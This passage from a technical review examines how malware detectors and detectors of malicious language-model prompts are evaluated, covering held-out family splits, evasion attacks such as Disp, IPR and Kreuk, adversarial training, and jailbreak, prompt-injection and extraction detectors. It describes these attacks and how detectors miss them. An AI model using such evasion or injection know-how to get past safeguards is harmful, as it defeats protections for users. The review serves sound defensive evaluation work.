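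### Bias from the selecting model

MalConv was used to choose the splits and was also one of the detectors compared. Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this problem with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used one model at a time to filter a test set, removing the questions that simple classifiers could answer from that model's internal representation of the text. They then ranked all 18 models on the remaining questions.

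Filtering with a model usually lowered that model's rank by several places and never raised it. The order of the other models also depended on which model was used as the filter. On one dataset, filtering with the strongest model left all 18 models with scores of 45% or less, so close together that a few answers could change the order. Human annotators also disagreed more often on the remaining questions.

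Patel and colleagues' results show some signs of the same bias. Their easy splits contain pairs of families on which MalConv did well, and their hard splits contain pairs on which it did badly. The byte-sequence model beats MalConv by 3.7 points on the ordinary task and by 13.8 points on the hard splits, but trails it by 6.4 points on the easy ones. One would expect this pattern if the selection favoured MalConv on the easy splits and penalised it on the hard ones, although the two models may also differ in how well they generalise.

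The selection bias explains MalConvGCT's large loss on the hard splits less easily than it explains the reversal on the easy ones. Selecting on MalConv's failures should hurt MalConv at least as much as MalConvGCT, yet MalConv did better on the hard splits. On the easy splits, selection may have helped MalConv, so the reversal there is less trustworthy.

Patel and colleagues deliberately used MalConv to choose the splits because it was a weaker model with different features from XGBoost's. They argue that using XGBoost to choose the splits could have made the test unfairly hard for an improved XGBoost. Although MalConv was the least accurate detector on the ordinary task, XGBoost still fell to 72.80% on the splits chosen with it, which suggests that the chosen families are hard for more than one kind of model.

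This is a good answer for comparisons between versions of XGBoost, but a fair comparison with MalConv would need a selecting model that isn't being compared. Phang and colleagues similarly advise against measuring difficulty with the model that created the test, and recommend evaluating many different models.

### The 2023 results since publication

Later researchers tested detectors on unseen families but chose the families differently. Joyce and colleagues used families that first appeared late in EMBER2024, and *VOLTRON* used separate families for training and testing without aiming for a particular difficulty. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have rerun the 2023 splits, repeated the search with a different selecting model or published a detailed criticism of the method.

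Later evidence is consistent with the general finding that a detector trained on a few families can do badly on others. However, only one experiment shows MalConv and MalConvGCT switching rank.

In the experiment by Dambra and colleagues, the static detector ranked first on known families, but the detector with both kinds of features ranked first on unseen ones. The unseen families were also smaller. The training set included only families with at least 100 files, and 780 of the 13,894 families in the collection were that large, according to Vitale. The change in ranking could therefore reflect differences between large and small families as well as between known and unseen ones.

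### Minimum sizes and other routine rules

Most evaluators don't choose families by difficulty, but ordinary rules for cleaning a dataset can have a similar effect. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) reports detection rates for 16 held-out ransomware families, which makes it possible to calculate the effect of a minimum size:

| Minimum files per family | Families left | Family-averaged detection | Pooled detection |
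|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 43.7% | 55.1% |
| 100 | 14 | 44.9% | 55.2% |
| 500 | 7 | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 52.4% | 58.1% |
| 2,000 | 3 | 60.7% | 60.5% |

Each family's detection rate is the same in every row. Raising the minimum to 2,000 lifts the family average by 17 points because the three largest families all have rates of about 60%. The pooled score rises by only five points, since those families already dominate it. The published F1 scores imply perfect precision, so either the system flagged no benign files or the test contained none.

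Even here, a family's size is not a reliable guide to its difficulty. WannaCry has 1,311 files and the lowest detection rate, 27.6%, while Qilin has 149 files and the highest, 63.8%. Setting a minimum family size would lower the average in a dataset where the large families are hard to detect. In the web-attack test by Kisielewicz and colleagues, for example, the trained models missed attacks from the largest family most often. Removing the small families from training as well would also tend to lower the scores.

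For family classifiers, a higher minimum number of files per family is more likely to raise the score. *On the Effectiveness of Binary Emulation in Malware Classification* (2022) raised the minimum from 100 files to 300, which reduced the number of families from 42 to 23 and increased average F1. The classifier had fewer families to choose from and more examples of each. Experiments in Vitale's thesis suggest that the number of families matters by itself. With 80 files per family, reducing the number of families from 670 to 70 raised a static family classifier's F1 from 0.848 to 0.906. The F1 of a static detector, which only has to separate malware from benign files, barely changed (0.958 against 0.964).

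A low minimum number of files per family leaves too few to test each family properly. *MARS* (2026), which identifies malware families from text descriptions of files, requires only five and has 287 Windows files from 17 families. In its five-fold test, a family with five files would contribute one test file per fold on average.

Keeping only files with confident family labels is more likely to raise a detector's score, because those files are probably less evasive, as Joyce and colleagues warn. The labels can also still be wrong. In *MOTIF*, requiring a clear majority name from antivirus products would have discarded 1,198 of 3,095 files (39%), and the majority name was wrong for 719 of the remaining 1,897 (38%).

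Selecting files by their behaviour can favour one kind of detector. Dambra and colleagues excluded files that showed no activity in the sandbox from their training families. This is sensible when the detector learns from behaviour, but some malware stays inactive because it has detected the sandbox. Applying the same rule to test files would remove malware that a dynamic detector would probably miss and a static detector might catch, so it can raise the dynamic detector's rank.

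## How the list of evasion attacks sets a malware detector's robustness figure

A detector's score in an evasion test depends on which attacks the test includes as much as a leave-one-group-out (LOGO) score depends on which malware families are included.

### What defines an evasion test

Five things define the test: what the attacker may change, how much, what the attacker knows about the detector, how many attempts the attacker gets, and whether the attack produces a working file or only altered features.

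The changes an attacker can make depend on whether they have the malware's source code. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, note that ready-made tools can automatically add material to a Windows program. Removing an imported function requires the source code, which someone who buys malware from its author may not have.

Attacks on image classifiers usually have to change the image only slightly, so that people don't notice. Users don't normally look at a program's bytes, so a malware author can make large changes as long as the program still works. But evaluators set limits, such as how much the file may grow or how many features may change.

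Some attackers know the model's internals or can read its scores, as in Zaro's tests, while others see only the verdict. The number of attempts matters for all of them. Gimenez and colleagues gave each attack 60 seconds per file, and an attack that fails in that time might succeed if given an hour.

Some attacks only alter the feature vector, which may then not match any possible program. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, argue that an attack must produce a working file, and that its changes must also look plausible and survive any cleaning the defender does before classifying the file.

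The table describes the attacks in that study of Android malware and in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, a study of Windows malware by Lucas, Pai and colleagues.

| Attack | What it changes | Limit | Attacker's knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreuk | Adds bytes at the end of a Windows file | File grows by 1%, 3% or 5% | Full | Working file |
| Disp | Moves code and fills the gaps | File grows by 1%, 3% or 5% | Full | Working file |
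| IPR | Replaces instructions with equivalent ones | No size limit | Full | Working file |
| PK-Greedy | Makes realistic changes to an Android app | Number of features | Full | Features of a possible app |
| EvadeDroid | Makes realistic changes to an Android app | Number of features | Verdicts only | Features of a possible app |
| PGD, JSMA | Change Android features directly | Number of features | Full | Features only |

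Evaluators also choose which files to alter. The Windows attacks work only on unpacked 32-bit programs that a disassembler can read, and Lucas and colleagues also required the original detector to classify each file as malicious with high confidence. Only 8,576 of their 13,906 malicious test files (62%) qualified, and they measured robustness on 100 of the smaller ones. Files that evaded antivirus products in the wild, like those in EMBER2024's challenge set, can't replace this test because they come without an unaltered version for comparison.

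### Adversarial training and the attack it leaves out

The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds altered malware, correctly labelled as malicious, to the training set. Lucas and colleagues write the goal as finding model parameters θ that minimise the sum, over all training files x with labels y, of

λ · max L(f(x′, θ), y) + (1 − λ) · L(f(x, θ), y)

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The maximum is over P(x), the set of permitted altered versions x′ of the file. The weight λ, often 0.5, balances altered and unaltered files. The attack has to produce new examples as the model changes during training. Adversarial retraining, a version that takes less compute, generates the altered files once and then trains a new model on the enlarged dataset.

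Finding the true maximum is usually impossible, so the model trains on the examples that one attack finds. It may learn to recognise traces of that attack without getting better at recognising the underlying malware. The formula also does not reward resistance to changes outside P(x).

Success against the attack used in training therefore resembles a high score on a known family. The equivalent of a LOGO test is leave-one-attack-out, which uses evasion methods as the groups. For a set of attacks A, the evaluator trains on altered malware from every attack except a, then measures R(a | A − a), the detection rate on malware altered by a. Comparing this with R(a | A), the rate when training includes a, shows how much of the robustness to a depended on training on that attack. Small variants of one method belong in the same group, for the same reason that Andromeda and Gamarue belong in the same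 family.

### Training against one attack and testing on others

Lucas and colleagues ran a similar test. They took a trained MalConv network and trained it further on up to 220,000 altered files, which made up half of each training batch. They then ran the Disp, IPR and Kreuk attacks against it for up to 200 rounds per file, and repeated the attacks five times. They set every model's threshold at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

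The table shows detection rates after the full training run, calculated from the published attack success rates. Where the paper's text gives no exact rate, the table shows the paper's verbal rating of the gain.

| Altered files in training | Disp | IPR | Kreuk | Unaltered malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 74% | 16% | 96% |
| Disp | 86% | 85% | 35% | 95% |
| IPR | 24% in one case | 90% | no gain | 95% |
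| Kreuk | moderate gain | 84% | 70% | 90% |
| All three | 86% | 87% | 79% | 91% |

Each rate in the Disp and IPR rows is an average over several versions of the training, except the 24% figure, which is a single result. The rates for Disp and Kreuk attacks are also averages over the three limits on file growth.

If Disp were the only attack in the test, training on Disp would appear to raise robustness from 10% to 86%. When the test includes all three attacks, the worst-case robustness of the Disp-trained models is 35%. Training on all three raises worst-case robustness to 79% but lowers detection of unaltered malware by five percentage points.

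Training a detector on Disp protects it against IPR almost as well as training on IPR, but training on IPR gives little protection against Disp. Lucas and colleagues suggest that training on either Disp or Kreuk helps against the other because both attacks insert runs of bytes chosen to mislead the model. IPR only replaces existing instructions, so its training examples contain few such runs.

Robustness transferred much better from small changes to large ones. Models trained on files enlarged by 1% resisted attacks that enlarged files by 5% about as well as models trained on the larger changes did. At least for these attacks, omitting a method is therefore a bigger concern for evaluators than omitting a somewhat larger version of a method already in training.

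How the attack chooses its changes also matters. Training on random Disp changes raised detection of Disp attacks only from 10% to 22%, while training on changes chosen to mislead the model raised it to 87%.

Lucas and colleagues tested the model trained on all three attacks against a collection of other changes, such as adding or renaming sections of the file. It caught 49% of the altered malware, compared with 23% for the original model. Training on the three attacks helped against unfamiliar ones, but much less than the model's detection rate of 79% or more on the trained attacks would suggest. The 49% is somewhat uncertain because five of the seven kinds of change occasionally break the program, so some of the files that evaded detection may have been harmless. The results also don't include a full leave-one-attack-out rotation, because Lucas and colleagues didn't train on pairs of attacks.

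### Android malware: the attack, the features and the model

Bostani and colleagues built a framework called Rubik to find out which findings about adversarial training depend on the setting. They used two datasets, with about 150,000 and 323,000 Android apps, and two feature sets. One feature set, DREBIN, is large and sparse, and they kept its 10,000 most useful features. The other, RAMDA, has 379. They compared a neural network, a decision tree and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weighted features. They trained over 1,000 models, which took more than six months.

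They trained with all four Android attacks in the table but tested only against the realistic ones, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid. The tests used 1,000 malicious apps that were classified correctly before being altered. Training with the realistic attacks was so slow that they did it on only one dataset.

For the neural network with DREBIN features, training on PK-Greedy raised detection by 63.6 percentage points against PK-Greedy but by only 0.3 points against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA, which ignores whether a real app could have the altered features, raised detection by 59.3 points against PK-Greedy and 48.4 points against EvadeDroid. An evaluator who tested only against PK-Greedy would rate PK-Greedy training about four points better and miss that JSMA training is about 48 points better against EvadeDroid.

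With DREBIN features, training on realistic examples often does not make detectors more robust than training on unrealistic ones, contrary to what earlier researchers had concluded. This is because training on a realistic attack mostly protects against that same attack. With RAMDA features, training on EvadeDroid gave the neural network and the decision tree strong protection against both attacks. Training the linear SVM on EvadeDroid raised its robustness to PK-Greedy by 31.7 points with RAMDA features, but only 0.5 points with DREBIN features. Bostani and colleagues think an attack can explore more of the vulnerable region when there are few features. They also found that training helps most when the attack used in training changes the same features as the later attack.

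The choice of model matters most for the cost of the defence. The next table gives the F1 score on unaltered apps from the smaller dataset, before and after training on three of the attacks:

| Model and features | No adversarial training | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, DREBIN | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| Decision tree, DREBIN | 81.4% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
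| Linear SVM, DREBIN | 86.1% | 72.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| Neural network, RAMDA | 82.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| Decision tree, RAMDA | 79.5% | 63.8% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Linear SVM, RAMDA | 71.3% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 70.9% |

The neural network loses almost nothing with any attack, while the linear SVM loses up to 20 points with unrealistic ones. Yet with RAMDA features and PGD training, the SVM's robustness against PK-Greedy was 75% to 78% at three limits, compared with 56% to 59% for the neural network. Ranking by robustness alone would therefore put the SVM first, even though it is the worse detector. A detector that flagged every app would have a robustness of 100%, so these comparisons need a fixed FPR, as in the Windows experiments.

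Full knowledge of the detector didn't always make an attack stronger. Neural networks trained on PGD usually did worse against EvadeDroid, which uses only the detector's verdicts, than against PK-Greedy, which requires full knowledge of the model. The two attacks can make different changes to the malware, and that difference can matter more than knowledge of the model. An evaluator therefore can't leave out an attack just because another has more access to the detector.

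Bostani and colleagues recommend measuring improvement relative to the room available. If R₀ is the detection rate on altered malware before adversarial training and R₁ the rate after it, both in percent, the relative gain is

100 × (R₁ − R₀) / (100 − R₀)

Raising robustness from 20% to 60% and raising it from 80% to 90% are both relative gains of 50%, since each halves the number of successful evasions. Relative gain is a fair way to compare training methods, but someone choosing a detector still needs R₁.

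Some differences between settings may be noise. When Bostani and colleagues raised the limit on feature changes in PGD training from 50 to 55 and then 60, the decision tree's robustness fell from 58.1% to 18.8%, then rose to 49.2%. They fixed the random seeds instead of repeating each run, so it is hard to tell whether the limit of 55 was really worse. Two test attacks are also weak evidence that a defence is broadly effective.

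### When the files are unfamiliar as well as altered

A detector may miss an altered file because of the alteration or because its training data included no files from that malware family. An evaluator who doesn't separate these causes can mistake a miss caused by the new family for a successful attack.

*A Unified Comparison of Tabular and Graph-Based Feature Representations in Machine Learning* shows how large the effect can be. Bettaieb, Lucca and colleagues trained a LightGBM detector on static features of 4,754 malicious and 4,754 benign Windows files, then attacked it with MAB-Malware, a tool that learns by trial which changes to make. The attack succeeded on at least 98% of the malware that the detector had caught. After they retrained the detector with altered versions of the training malware, it caught 99.9% of the files that had previously evaded it and came from the same collection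 as the training malware, but only 10.6% of those from another collection.

The retrained detector's low score on altered files from other sources does not by itself show that the defence failed to carry over to them, because the detector also did poorly on unaltered files from those sources. Its accuracy on the unaltered files fell from 76.4% to 53.2% after retraining. Half of those files were benign, so its detection rate was only 6.4 percentage points above its false positive rate (FPR). The FPR had been about 1% before retraining. If it stayed there, the detector caught only about 7% of the unaltered malware, and the alterations can hardly explain the low score on altered files. If the FPR rose, the detection rate was higher, and the alterations may have played a larger part.

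Bettaieb and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to a known side effect of adversarial training, in which a model trained to resist one kind of change becomes worse at handling others. They also tested a detector that represents programs as graphs, and the attack almost never fooled it. But the attack was designed for the tabular features, so they consider the graph detector's relative robustness uncertain.

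Most evaluators attack only files that the detector catches unaltered, so files it already misses don't count as evasions. But a file from an unfamiliar family may still score only just above the detection threshold, where a trivial change is enough to evade detection. Reporting known and unseen families separately would show this, as would a control with random changes. Checking which families appear in both the training data and the attacked files also helps, especially when the attacked files are newer. In *PhantomCall*, for example, one detector trained on files from 2024 and faced altered malware collected in 2025.

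### Guarantees for a stated set of changes

A formal guarantee avoids the need to try every attack by proving that no permitted change can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. Gimenez and colleagues define this for a set of changes M. Let φ(P) be the features of program P, f the model and τ its threshold. The detector is robust for M if, whenever changes in M can turn P into P′,

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

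One way to achieve this is to use a monotonic model, whose score never falls when a feature rises, with only features that the attacker can increase but not decrease, such as the number of sections in a file. No permitted change can then lower the score.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic model on suitably transformed features. The proof orders programs by the score the robust detector already gives them, so it doesn't show how to find such a detector.

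ERDALT tries to learn the transformation from examples of attacks. It assumes that each change shifts the features by the same vector δ in every file. Training pushes a linear layer L towards L(δ) ≥ 0 for every known δ, and a monotonic network on top of L computes the score. If the constraint holds, n known changes move the layer's output by L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0, so the score cannot fall. For example, if an attacker replaces one system call with an equivalent one, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1. The layer can learn to use their sum, which stays the same.

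The proof requires the full set of vectors δ to be finite and known during training. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust rather than certified. The EMBER features they used (an older version of those in EMBER2024) also include byte frequencies, and the effect of added bytes on a frequency depends on the rest of the file.

Eight black-box attacks from one software library were run on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. A detector was counted as resisting attack on a file only if all eight attacks failed.

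| Detector | Features | AUROC | Files resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 40 chosen by hand | 0.899 | 100% |
| Monotonic neural network | 40 chosen by hand | 0.690 | 100% |
| Neural network | EMBER | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | EMBER | 0.874 | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 0.930 | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 0.855 | 100% |
| Random forest | EMBER, only features no known attack lowered | 0.952 | 100% |

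Both networks in the first two rows resisted every attack, but only the monotonic one has a proof. Its 100% holds for every change in the stated set, including changes made by attacks that nobody has invented yet. The ordinary network's 100% was measured with eight attacks on 200 files, and is compatible with a true rate as low as 98.2% even for those attacks. However, getting the proof lowers AUROC from 0.899 to 0.690.

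The monotonic network with EMBER features has no such protection, because attackers can lower the values of many of those features. It resisted fewer attacks than the unconstrained network. ERDALT did much better than either network, but the random forest on selected features outperformed it on both measures.

ERDALT, adversarial training and feature selection all learned from 1,033 altered files, and Gimenez and colleagues used the same attack library throughout. They report no test in which the attacker knew the model's internals and none with an attack kept out of training, so it's unclear how ERDALT would perform in a leave-one-attack-out test. A new attack could shift the features in a direction that the linear layer never learned to neutralise.

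Even the certified version's guarantee covers only attackers without the malware's source code, so it excludes the malware's author. It also assumes that attackers can't reduce the number of imported functions, although packing often does.

*DRSM* (2024) offers a guarantee for a different set of changes. It adapts MalConv to classify separate windows of a file and combine the verdicts by vote. One continuous run of altered bytes can touch only a limited number of windows, say k. At worst, k votes switch from malicious to benign, so the verdict stays malicious if "malicious" leads by more than 2k votes. The guarantee holds whatever the altered bytes contain, but it doesn't cover changes scattered throughout the file, like those made by IPR. Attacks outside the guarantee may still fail, but measuring how often requires testing.

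### When a short list is enough

A short list of attacks can be the right choice if it matches a realistic attacker. A company worried about criminals who buy finished malware and run it through ready-made tools has little reason to test changes that need the source code. A longer list can also make a good detector look weak if it includes impossible changes, as with the altered network flows that broke arithmetic relations between their features.

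The resulting figure supports a claim only about that attacker. Suppose an evaluator tests only attacks that add or change bytes outside the program's code. Lucas and colleagues describe a simple defence that blanks out those bytes before classification, which greatly reduces the success of such attacks and keeps accuracy high. A detector with this defence would appear highly robust in this evaluation, but a real attacker could use an omitted method, such as Disp or IPR, which change the code itself.

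Attack lists are also kept short because testing takes so much computing time. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, by Lucas, Lin and colleagues, estimates that testing one detector against Disp, IPR and Kreuk had taken an average of 17 days of computing time. The paper's faster training method uses no working altered files, and in its best results the strongest of the three attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. However, the three attacks weren't truly held out, because the method deliberately imitates them. The paper also predicts a detector's worst-case robustness from quick measurements, and the predictions correlate strongly with the full results (r ≥ 0.90). These predictions can save much of the testing time when comparing many detectors, but they only estimate robustness to the same three attacks.

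## The same test on detectors of malicious prompts

A prompt to a language model can be malicious in several ways. A jailbreak is meant to make the model answer a request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in text that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email. An extraction attack is meant to make the model reveal hidden information, such as a password or the developer's instructions. Detectors of malicious prompts score each prompt and apply a threshold, as malware detectors do with files.

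Prompts have no code base to define a family, so researchers group them by attack method or by source dataset. A dataset holds the prompts that one team wrote or collected, and it may mix several methods. The choice matters because holding out one kind of group doesn't hold out the other. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) points out that the evaluation of an earlier detector, TaskTracker, kept some attack types out of training but took the training and test prompts from the same datasets. The detector could still have benefited from the format or style of those datasets.

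### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. One dataset had only 114 prompts, so Fomin merged it into a similar one, which left 17 folds. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign ones, and six contain both.

The detectors read a language model's activations, the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model as it processes it. For Llama-3.1-8B, each prompt becomes 4,096 numbers, taken from the last layer at the end of the user's message. Logistic regression then computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. Fomin did the same with three other language models and compared ordinary five-fold cross-validation, in which prompts from every dataset appear in both training and test, with the held-out test:

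| Language model | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, dataset held out | Published gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The last model's rounded scores would give a gap of 16.9 points. The true gaps may be slightly larger than published, because Fomin chose the layer for the Gemma and Qwen models by accuracy on the held-out datasets.

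Pooling may make the gaps too large, because the held-out AUROC combines scores from 17 separately trained detectors, which may not be on the same scale. The best threshold did range from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Ordinary cross-validation is less affected, since its five detectors train on nearly the same mix of prompts. Fomin could hardly avoid pooling, because AUROC can't be calculated for a dataset with only one class. For the six datasets with both classes, AUROC within each held-out dataset ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so pooling doesn't explain all of the failures.

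Six datasets come with their own test sets, which allows a comparison for each dataset. The table gives accuracy for the Llama-3.1-8B detector at a threshold of 0.5:

| Dataset | Malicious | Dataset in training | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
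| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different prompts from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. Held-out accuracy on Deepset is among the lowest, but the detector does almost as badly when it is trained on other Deepset prompts.

Enron contains only ordinary business emails, so a detector's accuracy on it is one minus the false positive rate (FPR). Holding Enron out of training raised the FPR from 0.8% to 17.4%. A test that holds out only attack families would not have shown this increase, because it leaves every benign source in training. Someone who puts a detector in front of an email assistant needs to know how it handles both new attacks and new kinds of harmless text.

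Some of the lost accuracy comes from the threshold. Over all held-out predictions, F1 was 0.793 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.848 at 0.01, so malicious prompts that score below 0.5 aren't necessarily hard to separate from benign ones. However, Fomin found the 0.01 threshold on the test data, so a developer could not have known in advance that it was better.

### Similar attacks, different results

The type of attack poorly predicts how well a detector will do on a held-out dataset. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful help, yet the Llama-3.1-8B detector caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. It also caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections delivered through software tools, while the detector built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them. Using a larger model did not ensure high detection. The Llama-3.3-70B detector caught 28.7% of InjecAgent using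 activations from one layer and 64.8% using those from another.

Fomin also held out whole categories of attack. With AdvBench and HarmBench both missing from training, detection of the two sets together fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Training on each set had evidently helped the detector recognise the other, much as training on DoS traffic seems to help with DDoS in Zaro's experiment. But detection of LLMail, a set of email injections, rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were also held out.

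Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B detector with two released ones, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard, by adjusting its threshold to match the FPR of each:

| Detector | FPR | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Fomin's detector | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
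| Fomin's detector | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |

The order within each pair of detectors depends on the category, so a benchmark made up mostly of harmful requests would favour Llama Guard, unlike one made up mostly of injections. On injections at a matched FPR, the activation-based detector beats Llama Guard but trails PromptGuard 2 by 17 points at 0.4% FPR, although Fomin says it leads the released detectors. The comparison is also uneven, because only Fomin's detector had each dataset removed from its training. The released detectors are fixed and may have been trained on some of these public prompts.

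### Do the classifiers learn to recognise the dataset?

Fomin attributes the gap to the fact that a classifier can learn where a prompt comes from instead of what makes it malicious. In 11 of the 17 datasets, all prompts have the same label, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to get the label right. For example, all the Mosscap prompts come with the same system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), which contains a secret password. A classifier could learn that prompts with this text are malicious and would then do very well on other Mosscap prompts.

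The datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the detector and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations into a much longer list of features, here 131,072, of which only about 47 are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

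This proves that the information is available to the detector but not that the detector uses it. To test that, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depends on a single dataset. If w is the feature's weight in the detector trained on all the data, and w₍₋ᵢ₎ its weight with dataset i removed, its retention is

r = the smallest value of w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w over all datasets i

If a feature's weight drops from 2 to 0.6 when one dataset is removed, its retention is at most 0.3. Fomin calls features with a retention below 0.5 shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

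A useful feature can also have low retention. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly recognises that attack will lose its weight when the dataset is removed. Mosscap contributes the most shortcuts and is the only dataset devoted to password extraction, so some of its shortcuts may be useful features with only one source of examples.

When Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts from the Llama detector, the average AUROC on mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

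Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas it should have risen if these directions carried only irrelevant information. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Detection of LLMail rose by 21.4 points, while detection of InjecAgent fell by 34.4. Information about the source and information about the attack seem to overlap in these models, so deleting one damages the other. Six other standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

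A detector that does well on prompts from familiar datasets but worse on prompts from new ones has a problem, whether it learned shortcuts or saw too few kinds of attack.

### Three, four and five attack families

The other way to form groups is by attack method. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, ran a leave-one-attack-out test three times, with three, four and five attack families in the pool. All five families add an automatically generated suffix to a harmful request. The three runs offer a rare chance to see whether the size of the attack pool changes which detector performs best.

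Their detector uses the language model's uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word). At each position t in the prompt, the model gives every possible next token v a probability p(v), and the entropy is

Hₜ = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible. The detector subtracts the typical entropy of the system prompt from Hₜ and divides by its typical spread, which gives a standardised value Zₜ. It then keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

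Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

The detector flags the prompt if W reaches a threshold h. A few surprising words don't raise W for long, but a suffix that keeps the entropy high does. The constant k controls sensitivity and is normally set to 0. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tried −0.5, which adds half a unit to W at every token.

The baseline measures perplexity, which is high when the model finds the text itself surprising. It averages this surprise over short windows of the prompt and uses the highest average as the score. The table gives the mean F1 on held-out families, averaged over six language models:

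| Families in the pool | Entropy detector, k = 0 | Entropy detector, k = −0.5 | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Four | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Five | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

With three, four or five families, the baseline wins at the detector's standard setting and loses at its more sensitive setting.

These leads of 0.01 to 0.03 are too small to be convincing, since the standard deviation across folds is 0.09 to 0.15 for the scores where Alshaalan and Rodrigues report it. The baseline has an advantage, because the researchers picked its best window length for each fold after seeing the held-out results. At k = −0.5, a prompt whose entropy stays at the typical level still gains half a unit per token, so longer prompts score higher. If the attacks are longer than the benign prompts, which is plausible because each has a suffix added, some of the improvement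 could come from length alone.

Both methods learn only a threshold from the attacks, so holding out a family can change only that threshold. In Zaro's test, dropping a family from the pool also removed training data from the other folds. That second effect is therefore mostly absent here.

### Why F1 falls when detection may not

In ordinary cross-validation at k = 0, the entropy detector's F1 was between 0.77 and 0.85, depending on the language model, but it averaged less than 0.5 on held-out families. AUROC hardly changed, averaging 0.89 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.87 to 0.90 on held-out families at k = −0.5. The detector therefore ranked attacks above benign prompts about as well on held-out families as in the ordinary test.

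Much of the fall in F1 may come from the mix of prompts in each fold. The full benchmark has 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts, but a fold has attacks from only one family. Four of the families have 200, 200, 312 and 200 attacks, and the remaining one has 100. Take a detector that always catches 80% of attacks and flags 15% of benign prompts. If each test includes all 1,012 benign prompts, its F1 is as follows:

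| Attacks in the test | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Benign prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,012 | 810 | 202 | 152 | 0.82 |
| 312 | 250 | 62 | 152 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 152 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 152 | 0.48 |

The detector is equally good in every row. Its F1 falls for the same reason that the EMBER2024 detector's F1 fell when benign files became more common.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues write that they tested each fold on the held-out family "plus benign prompts", without saying how many. If they used all 1,012 benign prompts, the folds have this imbalance. If they sampled only as many benign prompts as attacks, the folds are balanced and the detector really did get much worse.

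The published scores suggest that the folds were imbalanced. For the detector in the example, the average F1 over folds would be 0.65 with three families and 0.61 with four or five. It drops at four because the added family has only 100 attacks. The published averages follow nearly the same pattern. For both the baseline and the entropy detector at either setting, they fall by 0.04 when that family is added, then rise by 0.01 or 0.02 when the fifth is added. A family's size wouldn't matter in balanced folds, but the drop could also occur because the fourth family is harder to detect.

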